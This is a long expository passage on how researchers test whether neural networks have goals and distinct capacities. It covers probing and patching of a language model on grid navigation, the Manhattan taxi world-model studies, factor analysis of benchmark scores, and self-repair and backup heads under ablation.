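The model was also drawn to the useless key in another test. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it still included the rules that keys open doors and that a blocked agent must get the key first. The key was more a distraction than a competing goal, since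 the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. Each probe took the activity and a square's coordinates as input, and classified the square as "agent", "goal", "wall", "open" or "padding" (for squares outside a smaller grid). On grids of 11 by 11, a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1%. The reconstructed maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but also marked several neighbouring squares. Still, the probe's top prediction for each was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest grids.

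After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to read from its activity. Another probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with activity from before the reasoning, though it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So a researcher who looked only at activity from the end of the reasoning might find the next move but miss much of the plan.

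Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal picture of the grid. For every move, they worked out the best options on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% on sparse grids and 37.4% on the most crowded ones. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

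That may be true, but other results weaken the argument. If the decoded maps showed what the model believed, its moves should fit them better than they fit the true grid. On average across grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. The true grid fitted better at every size, and at every density except one. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were right on the true grid, depending on grid size. Many of the mistakes in the maps therefore probably come from the probe rather than the model.

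Arghal and colleagues reply that picking a single square for the agent and another for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But with more candidates, almost any move is optimal for some pair of agent and goal squares. A useful control would be to score the same moves against maps with equally large errors in random directions. If those maps accounted for nearly as many of the model's mistakes, the 57.9% would be weak evidence about its beliefs.

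The researchers also tried patching, which means copying activity from one run of the model into another. They used pairs of small grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that no move was best in both. Patching one layer at a time, at three different depths, never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once always changed it. In 144 control attempts, the move stayed the same, as it should have.

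Copying every layer at the words that describe the grid is close to showing the model the other grid. It confirms that the model uses the description, which its success at the task already suggested, but it doesn't identify a state that represents the goal. The failures with single layers don't rule out such a state, because the model may store the same information in several layers, and the unpatched layers may override the patched one. For now, the study meets the first standard with some blurring, and the second only with a very broad intervention. It measured only the next move after each patch, so it can't show that the model would have gone on to a new destination.

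### Is there a slot for the goal?

Researchers looking for a goal inside a network often assume that it has a *goal slot*, a single place that holds the current goal separately from the system's beliefs and its way of planning. A satnav has one. It holds the address the driver enters, and the same route-finder works for any address. If a trained network had a goal slot, an engineer could read it to learn the system's goal, and overwrite it to change that goal without harming the system's skills.

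A slot is most useful to a system whose goals vary while its skills stay the same. Neither the maze agent nor the Sokoban networks were trained that way. The corner was always at the top right, so the maze agent could have just learned to go in that direction. In Sokoban, the weights start a plan at every target on the board. Making the network keep boxes off the targets would probably require changing those weights, because there is no stored value marking targets as good that someone could edit.

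A slot is more plausible in a language model. The same weights can produce a path to G or to K depending on the instruction, so the difference must lie in the model's activity during the run. That difference could be spread over many layers and words, though. Arghal and colleagues' patches also changed where G was, not the instruction to go there. A more direct test would keep the grid the same, copy in activity from a run with the instruction "go to K", and check whether the model went to K from different starting points, including when a wall blocked its usual path. Success would come close to meeting all four standards.

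Even if the model had a slot for its goal, the slot might not hold everything that guides it. GPT-OSS-20B tended to go for a useless key that nobody had told it to fetch. A researcher who read "G" in the slot would be correct but would miss this tendency, which may come from associations in the weights.

Researchers can assess whether a system is goal-directed without knowing where it stores a goal, or whether it stores one at all. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera treat a policy as goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for many sparse rewards, meaning rewards that a system gets in only a few states. A classifier can estimate this by learning to distinguish policies that suit such rewards from policies chosen at random.

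For the same reason, it gives the same score to the courier that plans and the one that memorised its detours if their policies match. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the destination represented inside the planning courier and watch it head for the yard by whichever route was open.

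## Deciding whether a capacity is present, and whether it is one

If a researcher overwrites the destination inside the courier and the courier then stalls, the edit may have failed to change the courier's goal, or the courier may be unable to find its way to the yard. The researcher has to know what the courier can do to tell which. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an old philosophical answer to say that a model has a capacity if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across many test cases, the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

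### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to add if its answer changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Trying in this sense doesn't require a will. Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" shouldn't. A model instructed to always say 57 would fail when the number changed, and one instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would fail when the wording changed. Either could answer the original question correctly, but only by coincidence.

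Such coincidences also happen in real tests. The language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its scores dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds in a single trial could have a true success rate as low as 5%. Twenty successes in twenty trials would put the rate above about 86%, with 95% confidence. How reliable a system has to be depends on the task. The invented courier's 85 arrivals in 100 along route B might be good enough for parcels but not for donor organs. For a harmful capacity, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

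A single failure is also inconclusive, because the conditions may have caused it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when the room is dark. A language model's performance can similarly depend on conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the procedure for sampling words. Since the definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, a model that fails with ten prompts may still have the capacity, because it might succeed with an eleventh. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise notes that it is particularly hard to establish that an AI system lacks a capacity.

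Counting success under any conditions would make the definition too generous, since a prompt could contain the answer. A model that copies that answer isn't trying to work it out, so its success doesn't count. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison between two models should give each the prompt that suits it best, even if the prompts differ.

The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin's analysis is a model that can't try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the capacity. They acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a requirement that the model have some other action available that would produce hate speech if it tried that action. Ordinary safety training is less thorough, since unusual prompts or a little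 further training can often undo it. They therefore conclude that it usually makes models try less often without removing their capacities.

### The circle between goals and capacities

If a capacity is what a system succeeds at when it tries, we need to know its goals to measure its capacities, but we also need to know its capacities to infer its goals. For example, the invented courier stalled 15 times with A closed. If we assume that it wants to reach the depot, we will blame its driving. If we assume instead that it can drive the route, we will doubt that it wants to reach the depot. Neither conclusion is better supported than the assumption behind it.

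Harding and Sharadin's test for trying helps because it doesn't require success. The experimenter can move the depot and look only at runs where the courier stalls. If it now stalls on its way towards the new site, the depot's location was guiding it even on failed runs.

The experimenter can also measure the capacity when the courier has a different goal. Suppose earlier tests have shown that the courier heads for a charger whenever its battery is low. If it nearly always reaches a charger at the end of B, it can evidently drive the route. Everitt and colleagues also test ability separately, but they do not change the goal.

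These tests also require assumptions, such as that the courier can read its map. If it can't, it won't respond when the depot moves, even if it wants to get there. The experimenter therefore has to check map-reading separately, perhaps by seeing whether the courier can point to a mark on the map. The assumption that the courier can read its map is smaller than the one it replaces, and it doesn't depend on what the courier wants.

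Scoring can also make the reasoning circular. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding any output that fails the test for trying, then calculating reliability from the rest. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sums right, and 30 of its 40 wrong answers change when someone rewords the question. The test would treat those 30 as non-attempts, so the model would score 60 out of 70, or 86%. But the model may have been trying to add every time and been bad at it. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, but the problem here is that the discarded cases are mostly failures. A stochastic model makes this worse, because its answer may change even if the wording doesn't. Experimenters should at least compare how often each answer occurs under each wording.

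### Counting by scores that rise and fall together

Knowing that a system can do two things doesn't settle whether it has two capacities. One approach, which psychologists developed for human intelligence, is to test many individuals and see which scores rise and fall together. In *factor analysis*, a researcher tries to explain these correlations by a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. With a single factor, the standardised score of model *i* on test *j* is:

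yᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test reflects it, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is specific to that test. Two tests with λ of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes to many leaderboards the hypothesis that every test measures an unrelated ability. If that were true, the correlations would be zero.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten tests. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three factors, which roughly matched comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and an analysis of 60 models on 44 tests found eight. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding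 when to stop adding factors.

Zhu's study shows how two reasonable methods can disagree. Zhu analyzed 96 configurations of recent models, all with scores on the same twelve tests. Four of the tests imitated paid work or office-style tasks. A standard rule kept only one factor, and the four work-related tests didn't form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid one of those four tests and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors predicted better than one. The advantage was modest, and it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. One number may therefore summarize these models well even though it leaves out something useful for prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions one pattern that a single number omits: Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

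The general factor may also have little to do with how a model works. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factor is often a stand-in for model size. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything because developers improve many things at once. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and more powerful engines, so one number could predict both fairly well, even though draining the brake fluid wouldn't weaken the engine.

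Factor analysis can also miss a capacity completely. If every model in the sample can read the questions perfectly, reading won't cause any differences in the scores, even though every score depends on it. The method describes differences between models, but the courier's owner wants to know how many capacities one courier has.

### Counting by roles

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed explaining a single system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how they work together to produce it. A factory can make radios, for example, because its workers can each do a simple job and the assembly line puts the jobs in order. To reach the depot, the courier might track its position, work out which roads are open, choose one that leads towards the depot, and recognise the depot when it arrives. Each of these is a sub-capacity because of what it contributes to the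 trip.

However, several analyses may fit the same trips. A courier could instead store one complete list of turns for each pair of places and never track its position. The four roles are therefore a hypothesis about the courier until someone shows that something inside it performs them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) similarly argues that treating a capacity as a real cause of test scores is unconvincing without robust links between internal structures and behaviour.

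### Counting by separate damage

Researchers can look for those links by damaging the system. A *single dissociation* occurs when an intervention damages one performance and spares another. It shows that the two don't depend in the same way on whatever the intervention changed. But both may use the same resource, with one needing more of it. For example, if a radio and a lamp run on the same battery, the radio may fall silent as the battery weakens while the lamp still shines.

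A *double dissociation* adds an intervention with the opposite effect, such as breaking the bulb, which damages the lamp and spares the radio. The radio's greater need for power can't explain both results, so the two devices must differ in at least one other way. The double dissociation doesn't show that they are independent, since both use the battery. It also doesn't show that the radio has a part of its own. The case for two capacities is stronger if each intervention removes a specific part, leaves the other performance close to normal, and does much more damage than a random intervention of the same size.

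Some researchers have borrowed this approach from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared damage to two kinds of component: attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. Damage to the feed-forward layers led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, and damage to attention produced a different pattern of symptoms. This is some evidence of specialisation, but a double dissociation also requires each kind of damage to spare what the other impairs. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that damage to selected components can isolate separate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency.

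### A taxi driver with an impossible map

Researchers have both tested the behaviour of one type of language-like model and damaged its internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "NE". The networks learned to predict the next direction without ever seeing the map. The researchers trained some networks on shortest or nearly shortest routes, and others on random walks.

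By ordinary measures, the networks did very well. Their top prediction for the next move was legal almost every time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk network's activity with 99% accuracy. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows and seven columns. A program that drops its disks at random, without representing the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

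They therefore looked at longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk network did so consistently in only about half the cases. The researchers also tried to draw the street map that its rides implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

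Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi to take detours. When they replaced 75% of the random-walk network's moves with the legal move it rated least likely, only about 51% of its rides were valid. The networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes produced almost no valid rides once half their moves were forced. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were fragile because their maps were incoherent.

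### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. To find how the network represented each intersection, they took its average activity when the taxi was there and subtracted its average activity across all locations, which gave them a direction in the activity for that intersection. On new rides, these directions let them identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

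They then tested whether the network used this information. In one experiment, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they edited its represented position to another intersection that was also one move away but required a different move. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that was right for the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead.

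A street map needs connections as well as intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network represented the connections. They inserted an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersection's signal grew most. Out of 4,516 candidate intersections, the correct next one ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, linear probes identified where a legal move would lead in 89.2% of cases at intersections they hadn't been trained on. The map is therefore very accurate, though neither test recovered every street.

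The network also keeps track of where the taxi is rather than recomputing it from the list of moves. When the researchers erased the positions it had stored earlier in a ride, their accuracy in decoding the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the earlier moves lowered it only to 99%.

To choose between legal moves, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional part of its activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Pointing the compass in a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass also markedly changed the network's behavior.

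| Moves to the destination by the shortest route | Arrives, compass intact | Arrives, compass removed | Arrives, random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5% of the taxi's moves were still legal on the street map at every distance. This is a single dissociation between making legal moves and finding a distant destination. Making legal moves isn't trivial, since an intersection has on average about two legal exits out of eight possible directions.

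One measure counts moves and the other counts rides, so they aren't quite comparable. If 0.5% of moves were illegal and the errors were independent, about 39% of rides lasting 100 moves would include at least one. Even at the limit of 128 moves, about half the rides would have none, so illegal moves alone can't explain a fall from 94% to 23%. The researchers also examined only the next move in 2,500 cases. Removing the compass changed the network's preferred legal move in a third of them, but its top choice was still legal in every case.

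Another experiment separates what the network can do from what it usually does. Because the network learned from random walks, its successful rides were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. Changing its activity along a single direction reduced the ratio to 1.3, though slightly fewer rides ended at the destination. Its wandering therefore didn't mean that it couldn't find short routes. It had that capacity, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, if we accept the edit as a background condition and not as a change to the model.

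### Why the taxi still goes wrong

The flyovers are surprising given how good the network's map is. Beckmann and colleagues traced its mistakes to the way it stores positions. Almost all the variation among its 4,516 intersection directions fits into 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so many intersections have to share part of their signal with others (*superposition*). This normally doesn't matter because the signal for the true intersection is strong enough. If that signal weakens while other activity grows, the network may respond as if the taxi were somewhere else and choose a move that would be legal there.

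Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so mistaking one for another often does no harm. The network can then recover by using its record of recent positions.

The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. Training rides hardly ever reached this state, because they typically started nine moves from the destination, while rides in Vafa and colleagues' map test typically started 32 moves away. In a repeat of that test, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left in only 5.4% of the states, but those states accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The errors were therefore clustered, which may be why scattering errors evenly over correct rides gave a much better map.

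Detours caused the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues generated 10,000 rides in which they forced the least likely legal move 75% of the time, as long as the taxi could still arrive within its limit. It stopped at its destination on 63.6% of these rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. A single forced move didn't weaken the position signal any more than a move the network had chosen. The damage came from repeated detours, which left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, on routes unlike those in training.

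The comparison of continuations was misleading for a similar reason. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had identified that intersection correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. Moving the destination further away without changing the routes reduced the share of pairs that passed from 98% to 17%.

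If weak position signals cause the errors, strengthening them should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the signal for the taxi's true intersection:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move, map test | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs of routes with matching continuations | 52.4% | 69.1% |

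The improvements support their explanation. But the researchers had to work out the taxi's true position themselves, so the repair added reliable information that the network lacked. The improvements show that the rest of the network can use a good position signal, but not that the network could produce one itself. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, perhaps because the added signal was too weak or because something else is going wrong.

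### One capacity or several?

Tracking position, identifying legal moves and the compass have different roles, so a functional analysis gives three sub-capacities of navigation. It is less clear that they are three separate mechanisms. The same intersection signals represent both where the taxi is and which moves are legal there, so damage to those signals should affect both capacities. The compass represents the direction from the current intersection, so it presumably depends on position information too.

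That information may not need to be precise. The networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes had working compasses, even though Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% and 17% of intersections. A driver who knows only that he is in Harlem can still tell that Wall Street is to the south. But the decoding may have been poor partly because of the method. On one shortest-route network, a trained probe identified the position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages.

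The capacities also developed at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk network for 300,000 updates. After 1,500 updates, it represented the full set of legal moves correctly at 87% of intersections and had a fairly accurate compass, but they could reliably decode its position at only 9% of intersections. So a network can represent legal moves and direction without tracking its position precisely. This doesn't show that the capacities are independent, since one that develops early may come to rely on one that develops later.

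The study is a preprint on networks in an unusually simple world, where every move has one definite result. Its detailed account of the errors comes mainly from one network. The researchers also used language models throughout, including for experiment design and code, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, one good counterexample is enough to show that illegal moves and failed detours don't by themselves prove that a network lacks a faithful map. Vafa and colleagues' measurements remain valid, because Vafa's team defined recovering a map as allowing exactly the right continuations after every route, and the network didn't do that.

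The same explanation may not apply to larger language models. Vafa and colleagues also found that GPT-4 solved all of their fully specified seating puzzles, but often accepted different continuations after two descriptions of the same situation. GPT-4 may have had a good representation that it used unreliably, as the taxi network did, or it may have solved the puzzles without one.

Researchers could run the reverse experiment on the taxi by removing the information about legal moves and leaving the compass and position signal as intact as possible. They would then see whether the taxi still headed for its destination, even through buildings. If it did, the double dissociation would be complete. If its moves stayed legal, the researchers would have to check whether other parts of the network had taken over.

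## Finding a capacity's parts when other parts compensate

To find out whether other parts compensate for a removed one, researchers have to remove parts together as well as one at a time. Suppose the invented courier's network has two components, X and Y, and the courier takes a road towards the depot at 90 of every 100 junctions. The results below are also invented.

| Ablated (invented) | Right turns in 100 | Loss |
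|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | – |
| X | 85 | 5 |
| Y | 89 | 1 |
| X and Y | 20 | 70 |

From the single ablations, a researcher would expect to lose 6 right turns by removing both components. The courier actually loses 70, so 64 of them show up only in combination:

loss(X and Y) − loss(X) − loss(Y) = 70 − 5 − 1 = 64

There is no obvious way to divide the 64 turns between X and Y. Removing X first loses 5 turns, and then removing Y loses another 65. In the reverse order, removing Y loses 1 turn, and then removing X loses another 69. Averaging the two orders attributes 37 turns to X and 33 to Y. These add up to 70, but no single experiment would produce either figure.

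Activation patching has a similar problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method mixes together a component's own effect and its interactions with other components. In one well-studied network, the method made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they were.

A large interaction doesn't prove that X and Y can do the same job, because each turn is counted only as right or wrong. Suppose the courier takes whichever road has the higher internal score. The right road leads by 4, and X and Y each add 3 to that lead. Removing either leaves a lead of 1, so the courier still turns correctly. Removing both puts the right road 2 behind, so the courier turns the wrong way. Neither component responded to the loss of the other, and their contributions to the score add up. A researcher should therefore measure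 the lead, or *margin*, as well as counting right turns.

### Spare parts and self-repair

Two parts are *redundant* if they do the same job at the same time, like two lamps in one room. A *backup* does little until another part fails, like an emergency generator. Biologists use *degeneracy* to mean that structurally different elements perform the same function, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. For example, a lamp and a window both light a room. These categories overlap, since a diesel generator works differently from the power grid it backs up.

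The courier's 64 turns could come from any of these arrangements. Comparing Y's activity before and after removing X would help, because Y's activity would rise if Y is a backup that starts when X is removed, but not if Y was already working alongside X.

In a language model, researchers make this comparison by separating direct from total effects. Each component adds something to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the right word's score. Its *total effect* is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two. If a component adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes later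 in the model have made up the other 0.3.

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found three *attention heads* (units that move information between words) that copy the right name to the output, and called them "name movers". When the name movers were ablated, other heads compensated, and the researchers called eight of these "backup name movers".

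*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Mary's score normally led John's by 2.57. Without the three name movers, the lead was still 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects of all these heads. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their usual output reduced the lead by a further 0.57. This isolates the backups' response, since it leaves their ordinary contribution in place.

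*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the right answer. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads, although the model's compensation was incomplete on average. Training with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, could teach a model to compensate, but this model was trained without it.

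Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in ordinary text and in several families of models. They found it widely, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. They identified two causes, neither of which requires a backup:

- *Rescaling.* Before computing the final scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 20, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges everything else by 2%. The score then changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.
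- *Less erasure.* Suppose an early component adds 1 to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of this, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated part before anyone touched it. Similarly, if a car's brake pressed harder whenever the engine pulled harder, turning the engine down would also ease the brake. The car would slow less than expected, even though no second engine had started.

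The researchers tested this in four language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether factual statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the *core*, strongly influenced the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they had on the partner statement reduced the model's margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

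Instead of switching the core off, the researchers set it to a series of doses, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At each dose they measured the contribution, E, of a later part. This is how much of the margin disappears when they replace that part's activity with its activity on the partner statement. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results lay close to a line:

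E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A part with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because it contributes less to the right verdict as the core's signal gets stronger. A part with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Gemma, the fitted line for true statements gives these contributions:

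| Dose | What the core carries | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its normal signal | −1.06 |
| 0 | No difference between true and false | −0.33 |
| −1 | The signal for the wrong verdict | +0.40 |

Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) raises this neuron's contribution by 0.73, but the neuron still pushes against the right verdict, just less than before. A researcher who looked only at the rise might mistake the neuron for a backup. At λ = −1 the neuron does support the right verdict, because it pushes against the core, which now pushes towards the wrong one.

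The usual kinds of ablation are also doses, though the researcher doesn't choose them. If *m* is the midpoint between the core's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its normal value, then setting the core to any value *v* gives a dose of:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero more than reverses its signal on the true statement (a dose of −2) and doubles it on the false one (a dose of +2).

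Replacing the value with an average, say 4, would give a dose of 0 for this pair, but a dose of −4 for the higher-valued statement in a pair with values of 4.5 and 4.3. Copying the value from another statement gives a dose near 1 if both statements are true or both are false, and near −1 if one is true and the other false. Two studies could therefore disagree about how well a network repairs itself just because they used different doses.

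Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. At the test doses, the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The parts with the steepest slopes tended to have weights that matched the core's output, so the coupling seems to be built into the network. However, the weights predicted the ranking of the slopes better than their exact sizes, and couldn't predict their signs.

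Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 and varied the dose of two of its name movers. Ten heads from the published account lie in later layers, where the change could reach them, and seven of these responded linearly to the dose. All seven were counterweights, and they included five of the seven backups among the ten heads. The steepest slope was −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Earlier researchers had identified the head with the steepest slope as one that suppresses names the model is about to predict.

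This is good evidence that some apparent repair comes from couplings that exist before the ablation, but the evidence is narrow. Outside GPT-2, the researchers studied only one task, a true/false task with a one-word answer. They chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere in the networks. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and no longer fit the line.

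The two test doses also lay between doses the researchers had already used. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the fitted line did, so the response is smooth but not exactly straight. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that some parts switch on only after an ablation. No independent replication appears to have been published.

Gong and colleagues still call GPT-2's backups "dormant". They ablated each head other than the three name movers, both with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked these 141 heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance, so the backups were responding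 to the loss of the name movers in particular.

The two accounts can describe the same part. If a part has own = 1 and γ = −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core is neutral. It is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense, because ablating it alone does nothing, but it was already responding to the core in the intact model. It is more useful to ask whether "own" is positive. If it is, the part still supports the right answer without the core's signal, so it must be getting information about the answer from somewhere else. If "own" is zero or negative, as in the Gemma neuron, the part only works against the right answer less than it did before.

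### Is a backup part of the capacity?

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, *mutual manipulability*, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind something a system does. Changing the part must change the performance, and vice versa. The hippocampus passes this test for navigation in rats because damaging it makes them get lost, and its activity changes when they find their way through a maze.

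Suppose Y becomes more active whenever the invented courier is choosing a road, so it passes the second half of the test. It may still fail the first half, because ablating Y in the intact network reduces correct turns by only one in 100, which a researcher might dismiss as too small to matter. If the researcher requires a loss of at least ten, X fails too. The researcher would then count neither component as part of the courier's ability to choose roads, although ablating both nearly eliminates that ability.

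Testing Y after removing X solves this problem, because the system then loses 65 turns when Y is removed too. But if any background were allowed, almost any part might qualify, since a researcher could keep removing parts until the next one mattered. The background should match the capacity being studied. Y contributes little or nothing to the capacity to choose roads in normal conditions, but it is an essential part of the capacity to choose roads even after X fails.

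Y would be a second realisation of the same capacity if it could do X's job by a different method. To establish this, the researcher would need to show that Y's output still depends on the depot's location when X is removed, and that Y produces that output by different steps from X. High accuracy without X isn't enough, because Y may already have been doing the same thing as X, or the margin may have been large enough to keep the answer correct without X's contribution.

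Craver's test is harder to apply to counterweights. The Gemma neuron passes both halves, since changing it changes the margin, and changing the statement from true to false changes the neuron's activation. Yet in the intact model it works against the correct verdict. Whether it counts as part of the capacity depends on how we describe the capacity. A brake is part of a car's capacity to control its speed, but not of its capacity to accelerate. The neuron may be part of a capacity to judge statements without overconfidence, though Ahmad and colleagues didn't test for that.

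The case for counting GPT-2's backup heads as real parts is stronger. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, when nothing is ablated. The heads therefore seem to belong to GPT-2's general capacity to copy names, though on some inputs, such as sentences like the one about Mary and John, they seem to act largely as backups.

### Parts that need each other and parts that don't

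Researchers can also classify parts by how they combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the connections in a *circuit*, the set of internal parts responsible for some behaviour, into three types. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. Researchers can tell them apart by corrupting an input in a run that works, or by restoring an input in a run where all are corrupted.

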